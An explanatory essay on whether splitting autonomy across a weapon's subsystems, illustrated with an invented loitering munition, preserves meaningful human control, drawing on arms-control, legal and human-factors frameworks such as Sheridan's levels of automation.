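# Whether Splitting Autonomy Across Subsystems Preserves Meaningful Human Control

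## How autonomy is divided among a weapon's subsystems

A modern weapon or vehicle consists of subsystems, each of which performs one function. In a military drone, one subsystem steers, another runs the cameras, another searches the images for targets, and another sets off the warhead. Designers can build autonomy, the ability to perform a task without human input, into some subsystems and not others. A drone may fly across a front line and find a tank by itself, but attack it only when a soldier many kilometres away presses a button. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether that soldier controls the attack or only triggers its last step.

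The term "autonomous weapon" tends to obscure how autonomy is divided among subsystems, because it describes the whole machine as autonomous. In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 volume for NATO, Paul Scharre calls it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. His example is a self-driving car, which drives itself to a destination that a person picks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took the same view in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), focusing on which tasks the machine performs alone. Autonomous navigation raises few ethical or legal concerns, but autonomous targeting raises many. An operator's control over a function can also change during a single mission.

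### The functions in an attack

Authors divide the sequence of an attack differently, but a workable version has seven functions: navigating, sensing, classifying, nominating a target, approving, engaging and assessing.

Navigation software brings the weapon to the right area and keeps it there, usually by following satellite coordinates or a stored route. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) describe the Warmate family of munitions, whose flight settings include one that follows the operator's route and one that circles an area unaided. Meanwhile, the weapon's sensors (cameras, infrared detectors, radar or radio receivers) collect data about the ground below.

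Classifying means inferring from those data what is there. Automatic target recognition software looks for patterns in the data and compares them with stored examples. It often recognises tanks by their shape and height, and submarines by their sound. The stored pattern is called a target profile, and as Bode and Watts point out, it can only approximate what the user means to strike. In the next step, target nomination, the machine proposes an object or person for attack. Someone has to set rules in advance for how close a match must be and which of several matches takes priority. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars, carries several pre-programmed scenarios for this purpose, and if it cannot find a target of the preferred kind, it goes on to a secondary one.

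Approving is the decision to attack the candidate target. Engaging is carrying out that decision. In many weapons it includes terminal guidance, which automatically steers the weapon onto a chosen target in the last part of its flight. In the Ukrainian drones that Breaking Defense (2025) described, a person selects the target and software then flies the drone the final 100 to 1,000 metres. According to SIPRI, most guided munitions use autonomy only at this stage, to reach a target or location that people have already assigned. Assessing, the last step, determines whether the weapon hit, what it damaged, and whether the target needs a second strike. A different aircraft may help with this step. The MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone, can mark a target before a strike and help to examine the result afterwards.

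### A loitering munition as an example

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until a target turns up, then dives into the target and explodes. Crews aim an ordinary guided missile at a known object, but they send a loitering munition towards an area, so, as Bode and Watts note, they often do not know where or when it will strike.

Designers divided the work differently in two Israeli models. The Harpy searches for radar signals on frequencies its crew has specified, and can home in on a matching radar and destroy it with no further human assessment. The later Harop has a camera and a two-way data link. Bode and Watts identify four points at which its operator can exercise control: choosing the area, redirecting the flight, inspecting the target on video before authorising the attack, and calling the attack off.

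The example used here is an invented munition that falls between these two. Its crew draws a search area on a map, chooses the target types (armoured vehicles and artillery) and launches it from a truck. It then flies without human input. It scans the ground with video and infrared cameras, classifies the objects in view, and nominates any that match a chosen type closely enough. For each nomination, the operator sees a picture on screen with a box around the object, a label such as "armoured vehicle" and a score for how closely it matches. The munition keeps circling until the operator answers. If the operator rejects the nomination, the munition resumes its search, and if the operator approves, it dives and steers itself onto the target.

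| Function | Who or what performs it | The operator's part during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Machine | None |
| Sensing | Machine | None, though the operator may watch the video |
| Classifying | Machine | None |
| Nominating a target | Machine | Receives the nomination |
| Approving | Person | Approves or rejects |
| Engaging | Machine | Can abort the dive until a few seconds before impact, if the radio link holds |
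| Assessing | Person | Judges the result from the last video or from another drone |

A list like this, which gives a level of automation for each function, is the machine's automation profile. Researchers often rank the levels on a numbered scale. Link failures also need a rule. If the link fails before an approval, the example munition keeps circling until its battery runs low, then flies to an empty spot and destroys itself. If the link fails after an approval, it continues its dive.

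Suppose the cameras capture 200 vehicles in an hour over a contested road. The software discards 197 as poor matches and nominates the other three. The operator rejects two, a tractor and a burnt-out hulk, and approves the third, which the munition hits a few seconds later.

### In the loop and on the loop

The human's role is usually described in terms of a decision-making loop. SIPRI reproduces the best-known version, which the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon can deliver force only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon selects targets and delivers force with no human input. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead when the human is on the loop but not when the human is in it.

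By 2017, SIPRI had counted 154 systems with some autonomous targeting capability. In 50 of them, target recognition helped an operator who decided whether to engage, while 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles.

Neither phrase fits the example munition as a whole. Nobody steers it during the search, so the human is out of the loop for navigation, and the same is true for classification. The operator is in the loop for the attack, which requires approval. During the dive, the operator is on the loop because the munition continues unless the operator aborts. If jamming cuts the link during the dive, the operator is out of the loop. A single flight can therefore involve all three relations, and calling the munition "human in the loop" describes only the approval.

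The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" conflict even when they describe only the decision to attack, as they do in much public discussion. On a scale that Bode and Watts print, based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a human who approves attacks on targets that the system has identified is *on* the loop. The operator of the example munition does this. Human Rights Watch's wording puts the same operator *in* the loop, because its test is whether force requires a human command, and manufacturers of loitering munitions also advertise the arrangement as in the loop. Sharkey's scale also considers how the person settled on the target, and it reserves its top level for people who deliberate about a specific target before they start an attack. Oddly, it also counts an operator who chooses from a list of machine-generated targets as in the loop, so the example munition would apparently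 change category if it showed its three nominations side by side and let the operator pick one.

The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can run a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in the field the operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target.

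### Why designers divide autonomy

In current wars, the most pressing reason to automate some subsystems is the loss of radio links. Most drones still need a continuous connection to a person to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut this connection. A drone that navigates by itself can keep flying without it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reported that around 10 to 20 percent of Ukrainian drone strikes reached their targets under manual control, compared with around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. The study relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and a strike could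 count as a success if it hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even so, a gap that wide would explain many purchases of autonomous navigation systems. By August 2026, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал was reporting in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that more drones were being used that can finish their task after jamming has cut off the operator.

In the example munition, approval is the only function before impact that needs the radio link. The designer has reduced the need for radio contact to the time it takes to send a picture and receive an answer, but cannot eliminate it without giving up the approval.

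Some functions require more speed than others. SIPRI found that militaries used target recognition mainly where a target lay beyond the operator's sight or moved too fast for a person to identify and track. Steering in a dive also requires speed, because it takes many corrections a second, and a pilot working through a delayed video feed makes them badly. An operator can usually take a minute to decide whether to attack a parked howitzer. Air defence often leaves less time, which gives designers strong reasons to automate the engagement too.

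Workload is another reason to automate. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a strike with one small first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, can occupy three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. SIPRI cites a US Air Force study that found that letting one pilot control several aircraft could cut personnel by half or more. Long flights add to the pressure to automate, since a weapon like the Harpy NG can circle for nine hours, far longer than anyone can watch a screen attentively. Automation also shortens training, and the 2025 CSIS study reports courses of 30 minutes to a day for drones with autonomous features.

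Suppliers have made it easy to automate a drone piecemeal. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explained that an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, gives an ordinary drone two main functions, autonomous navigation and automatic target recognition. An army can add these functions without replacing its drones or changing who decides to fire.

These pressures all favour more automation, and the main constraint on it is legal. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These judgments depend on context. SIPRI found in 2017 that recognition software could match an object to a type but could not tell whether civilians were near it, and that only one known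 system, a retired sentry robot made by Samsung, could detect a gesture of surrender. Recognition has improved since then, but more accurate recognition does not by itself settle whether an attack would be excessive. Commanders have also had doubts. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times, and controversy over autonomous targeting helped to end several American and European programmes for loitering munitions that would have attacked on their own.

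Designers tend to automate the functions before and after the attack decision and leave the decision itself to a person, but they could choose otherwise. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone selected and hit a target by itself, within a map that people had drawn.

### The question and two answers

Diplomats and lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for the standard that people should have real, not merely nominal, control over the use of force. There are two competing views on whether a person who approves each attack but does little else meets this standard.

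On one view, the division preserves control because a person still decides whether to attack and what to attack. Flying to an area and scanning it harm nobody, a target nomination has no effect until someone accepts it, and terminal guidance carries out an order that a person has given. People also already rely on machines for these surrounding tasks. Williams and Scharre's volume describes a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. Automation helps to detect and identify the enemy and guides the missile to it, but the pilot still decides whether to use force and against which aircraft. The big change, on this view, would be a weapon that chose and attacked specific targets without such a decision. Operators who don't have to steer or search may even judge better, because they can give more attention to whether to attack.

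The opposing view is that a person still formally makes the decision, but the machine determines much of it. By the time a nomination reaches the screen, software has settled where to look, what counts as a match and which objects a human will consider. The operator sees the target through the same sensors that produced the nomination, and may have little time and no other source to check it against. SIPRI (2020), in work with the International Committee of the Red Cross, raised the concern that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between human decisions to use force and their consequences. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting in loitering munitions may already have made human control over specific targeting decisions "more nominal than meaningful". In the example, the operator assessed three vehicles after the software had assessed all 200, using a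 rule that the operator had no part in writing.

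## What meaningful human control requires

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy towards autonomous weapons. No treaty defines the phrase, and its meaning comes from the conditions that campaigners, analysts and philosophers have attached to it. Their lists overlap but differ on how much the person authorising an attack must know, and on whether that person must exercise control during the attack or can do so beforehand.

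### The first lists of conditions

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises Article 36's three requirements as information, action and accountability. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects, and they need to know why any particular object was nominated as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The need to know why an object was nominated applies directly to the example munition, whose operator sees a label and a match score. These show how closely the object fits the profile but not which features produced the fit.

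In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour limits on military robots, proposed stricter minimum standards. A commander should have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes since planning. The commander should also be mentally engaged in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary, and what incidental harm is likely. There should be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

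Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, objected that armies have rarely if ever met such standards. Since the invention of the catapult, crews have fired projectiles they could not call back at places they could not fully observe. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition excluding most weapons in history does little to explain what is new about autonomy. The objection is weaker for a loitering munition, because a catapult's crew picks the target before release, whereas the example munition's crew may know little at launch about the vehicle on the screen half an hour later.

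To find a standard that soldiers could meet, Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people already control force, including infantry entering a building, pilots, warship crews, and the operators of automatic defences that at least 30 countries use against incoming missiles, rockets or planes. They concluded that control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful, and to work with a weapon that the designers' testing and the army's training keep under effective control. Nobody needs all the information, since a pilot may rely on the planners and lawyers who chose a target, but each person remains responsible for their own part. Because this method treats present practice as a sample of adequate control, it can hardly show that any present practice falls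 short.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from the premises that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not substantively control the weapon. They then listed four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Article 36 had not listed predictability and time as separate conditions in 2013.

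Roff and Moyes apply these elements to each individual attack. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol places its duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that people must exercise judgment attack by attack, at the tactical level. Approving a campaign therefore does not give a general control over each strike in it, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a human order. They acknowledge that the law does not specify how large one attack can be. An attack can include several uses of force against several objects. If a crew launched 12 of the example munitions across a valley, without the approval step, and called all the launches one attack, a single order could cover 12 strikes on vehicles that nobody had yet seen. Roff and Moyes want an explicit requirement of control partly to prevent such a broad reading of "attack".

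### Whether the term is too vague

These lists leave open questions such as how much information is adequate and how early an intervention must come to be timely. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that would appear to resolve the problem but only shift the argument to the word "meaningful". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, report similar complaints from other critics, who say the concept is ill-defined, ignores the circumstances in which people operate a system, and gives designers no concrete guidance.

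Roff and Moyes regard the openness of "meaningful" as useful. They think governments have to negotiate what it means, and that where to draw the line is a political choice as well as a technical one. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes the term as a placeholder and accepts "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" as alternatives, though with different overtones. "Meaningful" arguably brings in the dignity of the people under attack, while "sufficient" suggests a minimum. US policy uses another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Roff and Moyes add that the obvious alternative, only requiring compliance with existing law, is no more precise, because key legal terms are also open to interpretation.

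Their reply works well for diplomats, who need a phrase that many governments can sign, but it helps engineers less. Two engineers could accept the standard and still disagree about the example munition, because one considers a picture and a score adequate information and the other does not.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 18 November 2026, it warned in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that governments need to act at once if people are to keep meaningful control over force. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that talks in Geneva ended that week without a firm commitment. On 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected any weapon, technology or method of war that would put the conduct of hostilities beyond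 the limits of human control, in a statement to the UN Security Council, *ICRC president* (2026).

In August, the ICRC urged governments in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep draft language that requires human judgment and control, adequately predictable and reliable identification, selection and engagement of targets, and testing in realistic and variable conditions. It called the testing and reliability requirements essential to making control meaningful. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people, and restricting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time of the strike, but a tank is much less likely to stop being a military target.

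Most of these rules would probably not apply to the example munition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a pre-defined target, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Since the operator must approve each strike, the munition appears to fall outside the definition, even if the approval is poor. The operator is still covered by the ICRC's legal point that machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination.

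### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, which concerns the kind of control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, including van den Hoven, present the theory as two necessary conditions.

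The tracking condition is that the system, meaning the people and the machine together, responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The authors compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but stays put when only the humidity changes. The tracing condition is that one can trace the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs it or interacts with it.

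Suppose the example munition nominates a howitzer, and then a school bus stops beside the howitzer. The bus is a strong reason to hold fire, so a system that tracks moral reasons has to behave differently. The recognition software may still nominate the howitzer, because a howitzer beside a bus can match the profile as well as a howitzer alone. The system as a whole tracks the reason only if the bus appears in the picture and the operator notices it and rejects the nomination. If the software crops the picture tightly around the howitzer, the operator cannot respond to the bus.

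Neither condition strictly requires anyone to approve an attack. In principle, a weapon without an operator could track moral reasons if its software responded to the right features of the scene, and an engineer's understanding could satisfy the tracing condition even if the operator had none. The theory therefore differs from Roff and Moyes's attack-by-attack rule. It sets a stricter standard for approval, which must make the system responsive to reasons, but leaves open whether approval is needed at all.

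### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found these conditions hard to translate into engineering, and derived from them four properties that a design team can work on. They used structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, and illustrate the properties with an automated car and a hiring system. The properties are therefore reasoned proposals without experimental support.

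The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers already specify an operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation can work. The moral version also specifies the circumstances in which the system ought to operate. For the example munition, it might exclude a village on market day even if the cameras work perfectly there.

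People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control, neither is controlling the car. The representations have to include moral reasons as well as positions and speeds, and both people and machines must be able to update them as circumstances change.

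A further property concerns the relation between ability, authority and responsibility, which the authors take from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues. It amounts to a simple ordering:

ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have the authority to perform. Ability includes skill, tools, information and time. A car that warns its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability but not the driver's authority. The paper's other example, a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off the software's recommendations, is close to the case of the munition.

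Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. An investigator should also be able to start from any consequence and readily identify the human decisions that led to it, which requires records of choices about design, use and policy. Together, these requirements may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

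### What the person is there to do

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini approach the standard through three roles that a person serves. The person acts as a fail-safe, helping to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. The person also bears responsibility, so that someone can be held legally accountable if the attack is unlawful. Finally, the person acts as a moral agent, ensuring that decisions about other people's lives, bodies and property are not left to a machine, which is not a moral agent.

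Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one level of control suits every weapon, but they also see a danger in letting each army choose its own. They propose stricter human control as the default, so anyone who wants looser control has to justify it. Control would be looser only where states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use, and defence against incoming missiles is the obvious candidate.

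One person can fill some of these roles but fail at others. An operator who cannot tell a tank from a tractor is a poor fail-safe, but a court could still try that operator.

### Approving without being able to judge

The example munition could send pictures so blurred that every vehicle looks like a grey block, with a label and score attached to each picture. With no other information, the operator could not tell a good nomination from a bad one, but the munition would not strike until the operator pressed "approve".

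The operator is a cause of each strike, but Horowitz and Scharre use an older thought experiment to explain why that is not enough for meaningful human control. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person has no information about the context or the consequences, and replacing them with a wire would result in the same shots.

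The munition's operator has something that the person in the room lacks, a power of veto. Yet a veto improves the choice of targets only if its use depends on whether the nomination is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes 100 nominations, of which 90 are correct and 10 mistaken, and that the operator rejects a fifth of them out of general caution. Since the operator cannot tell them apart, the rejections will on average remove 18 correct nominations and 2 mistaken ones. That leaves 80 approvals, 8 of them mistaken. The error rate was 10 percent before the operator's review and is 10 percent after it. In general, if approval is independent of whether a nomination is mistaken, then

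P(mistaken | approved) = P(mistaken)

The veto still has some value, because fewer strikes mean fewer mistaken strikes, and an operator who hears by radio that a ceasefire has begun can reject everything. The veto gives the operator real control over whether the munition attacks, but not over which of the grey blocks it hits. In their work on air defence, Bode and Watts count the ability to scrutinise the machine's targeting as one of three conditions of control.

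An army can order that the operator be legally responsible for every strike, but the order does not make the pictures any clearer. Roff and Moyes point out that legal responsibility normally depends on control. A commander is liable for negligently failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only if she had effective control over them. Punishing her without it would be strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as ethical or legal scapegoats for systems they could not influence. In their ordering, the operator with the blurred pictures has full authority and full responsibility but very little ability. The engineers who set the threshold for a match have influenced every nomination but may have no legal responsibility for any of them.

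An attack can still be under human control when the target appears to the operator as a grey block. If scouts have just established that the only vehicles on the road are enemy tanks, the operator has good grounds to approve it. Horowitz and Scharre allow this kind of reliance on other people's decisions, as long as it is not blind trust. In that case most of the control comes from the scouts and planners, and the approval adds little. There is a separate dispute about how far planning, command and certification can substitute for judgment during an attack.

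### Which conditions a single subsystem can meet

In its 2017 paper, Article 36 observed that some conditions of control depend partly on the technology and others on the wider framework of its use. It also pointed out that when a weapon's functions are spread over several machines, reviewers have to assess them together. If an armed drone under direct human control begins to take targeting instructions from a separate computer, the whole arrangement needs a new review, even if the drone looks the same.

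This suggests that a subsystem can meet a condition alone if engineers can verify the condition by examining that subsystem, without knowing who will use it, where, or with what other equipment. If verification requires knowing any of those things, only the whole system, including its people, can meet the condition.

| Condition | What can meet it | In the example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance within stated limits | One subsystem | The classifier recognises vehicles at a known error rate in test conditions |
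| Transparent operation | One subsystem | The nomination software displays the features behind a match |
| A positive human action before force | One subsystem | A lock prevents the dive until an approval arrives |
| A means of aborting | One subsystem | The guidance software accepts an abort command |
| Limits on area and duration | One subsystem | The navigation software keeps to the search area and a time limit |
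| A record of commands and actions | One subsystem | A recorder stores each nomination and answer |
| Predictable effects | Whole system | Effects depend on who and what is on the road that day |
| Adequate information about target and context | Whole system | The camera, the software, the radio link and the briefing all affect what the operator knows |
| Time to judge and intervene | Whole system | Time depends on the target's speed, the link and the operator's workload |
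| Tracking | Whole system | Someone or something has to respond to the school bus |
| Tracing | Whole system | At least one person understands the munition and the moral stakes of using it |
| Ability that matches authority and responsibility | Whole system | The operator can distinguish good nominations from bad ones |
| Accountability | Whole system | Investigators can identify who decided what, and superiors or courts can act on it |

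Several familiar terms belong to both groups, with a different meaning in each. "Predictability" can mean that a classifier performs as it did in testing, which a laboratory can check, or that a commander can foresee what the munition will hit, which also depends on where and when it is used. Roff and Moyes note that the technology's characteristics cannot ensure control without an understanding of the context. "Intervention" also has two meanings. The guidance software may accept every abort command, but an abort is useful only if the operator discovers the mistake before the explosion.

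Even a condition that one subsystem can meet may have to change when another subsystem does. Article 36 says, for example, that a weapon with broad target profiles may need tighter limits on its area and time of operation than one with narrow profiles. If a software update widened the example munition's profile from "armoured vehicle" to "military vehicle", the navigation software would still keep the munition within its search area, but that area might now be too large.

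An automation profile describes functions one at a time, so it leaves out most of what determines the whole-system conditions. Two munitions could have identical profiles in which a machine searches for and nominates targets and a person approves them. If one sends clear video and a nomination every 20 minutes, while the other sends a blurred still every ten seconds, the second operator has far less chance of exercising meaningful control.

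## Levels of automation and the allocation of functions

The best-known scale for the entries in an automation profile comes from research on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could remotely operate underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were nearing the depths their bodies could stand, and robots of the time could not work alone on jobs that differed on every dive. The practical course was to add some computer help to arms that a person still controlled. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of work between person and computer on ten levels.

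Later authors usually quote a shorter wording that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The table paraphrases that wording and applies each level to the example munition's decision to attack.

| Level | What the computer does | Applied to the decision to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator searches the video and picks a target unaided |
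| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Software marks every vehicle in view |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software marks the three closest matches |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software marks the closest match, and the operator starts the attack separately |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The munition dives if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | The munition dives after 30 seconds unless the operator objects |
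| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The munition strikes and reports the strike |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The munition strikes and reports on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The munition strikes, and its software selects which strikes to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The munition strikes and accepts no commands |

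The example munition is at level 5. For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because it moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", in Human Rights Watch's terms. Levels 2 to 4, by contrast, differ in how many options the computer presents, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it reports after acting. The scale therefore combines at least three questions: who generates the options, whose consent an action needs, and what the person learns about the action.

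Sheridan later commented that the levels in his scale "have been taken more seriously than were expected" (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

### A separate level for each stage

A single level of automation poorly describes a machine that does some things alone and others only with permission. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level and loosely based on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A car's satellite navigation, for example, finds the car's position and analyses traffic by itself, suggests a route, and leaves the steering to the driver.

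The ten levels describe decisions, so applying them to the other stages takes some interpretation. A reasonable profile of the example munition looks like this:

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The munition flies its search and points its cameras alone, and the operator can open the video | 8 |
| Analysing information | Software classifies every object and shows the operator only those it scores as close matches | 9 |
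| Deciding | The munition proposes an attack and waits for approval | 5 |
| Acting | The munition dives by itself, and the operator can abort for most of the dive | 6 |

In short form, the profile is (8, 9, 5, 6), which applies only while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link during the dive, the last number becomes 10 because the munition then accepts no commands. Damage assessment has no separate number because it begins a new round of acquiring and analysing information.

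The model doesn't specify whether target nomination is part of analysis or part of deciding. Software that nominates a vehicle has only informed the operator in the first case, but has already done some of the deciding in the second. Level 5 seems to assume the second, because the person approves the computer's own suggestion. People who disagree about whether the operator controls the attack could accept all four numbers and still put nomination in different stages.

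Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a level of automation by first asking how it would change the operator's workload, understanding of the situation, reliance on the machine and skills, and then considering how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. They were more cautious about automating high-risk decisions than about automating the gathering and analysis of information. The example munition follows that advice, at least on paper. But the advice depends on the information being reliable, and an operator who sees three of 200 vehicles has little means of checking whether it is.

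### What a profile cannot show

It is tempting to summarise a profile with an average. For the example munition, the result is

(8 + 9 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 7

At level 7, a machine acts first and informs the person afterwards, which the munition must not do when it attacks. A weapon with the profile (5, 5, 8, 10) also averages 7. Its operator approves each camera movement and each label, but the weapon then decides on its own whether to attack and carries out the attack without accepting commands.

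The deeper problem is that levels are ranks, like finishing places in a race. They give an order but not the distance between one place and the next, and an average assumes that all the distances are equal. Take two simple machines with two functions each, one at levels 5 and 9, the other at levels 6 and 7. Their averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first machine looks more automated. Someone who thinks that losing the need for approval is an especially big step could add 3 to every level from 6 upwards, which leaves the order of the levels unchanged. The averages are now

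(5 + 12) / 2 = 8.5 and (9 + 10) / 2 = 9.5

and the second machine looks more automated. Nothing in the scale makes one numbering more correct than the other. Ranks support a comparison only when one profile is at least as high as another at every stage and higher at one or more. A munition at (8, 9, 6, 6) is more automated than the example, but no such ordering exists between (8, 9, 5, 6) and (5, 5, 8, 10).

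Two munitions with identical profiles can differ in what the operator can instruct them to do, as well as in the quality of their pictures. In the example, the operator can only approve or reject a nomination. A second version of the munition, with the same airframe, cameras and recognition software, could also let the operator instruct it to fly round and photograph the vehicle from the other side.

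Both versions have the profile (8, 9, 5, 6). Suppose each nominates 20 armoured vehicles, 16 of them enemy fighting vehicles and 4 of them armoured ambulances. Each ambulance has a red cross visible from one side only, and the first picture shows it on two of the four. The operator of the original version rejects those two and approves the other 18 nominations, including two ambulances. The operator of the second version asks for another picture whenever no cross is visible, finds all four ambulances, and approves only the 16 fighting vehicles.

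A defender of levels could answer that the extra request lowers the level for acquiring information. But the scale has no step for a machine that searches alone and also takes requests, so another scorer could just as reasonably leave the number at 8. A finer scale that included this feature would also need entries for many others. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, warn that adding hierarchies for stages and functions tends to produce descriptions of individual cases rather than the general predictions designers had hoped for.

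### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department abandon levels of autonomy altogether. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them unhelpful to designers and even "counter-productive", because they directed attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together.

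The task force thought that the armed forces were using too little automation, and that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines beyond human control. In its view, Sheridan had provided a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, and military planners had treated the levels as stages to advance through. They set milestones for what the computer should do, which produced brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed. The levels also implied that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, although a person may control one function while the computer performs another.

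The Defense Science Board proposed examining each design from three angles instead of using levels. The first is rank, since a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions. The second is time, since the best division of work may change between take-off and landing. The third is trade-offs, such as that between the best performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones. For the example munition, examining rank brings in the crew that draws the search area and chooses the target types. The four-number profile omits these people, but their decisions before the flight limit everything the operator sees.

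Giving each function its own level answers part of this criticism, because the example munition's profile doesn't assign one level to the whole machine and can change when the link fails. But the profile is still a list of what the computer does, and the two versions of the munition show how much such a list can leave out about the operator.

People in other industries have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings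 on levels asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

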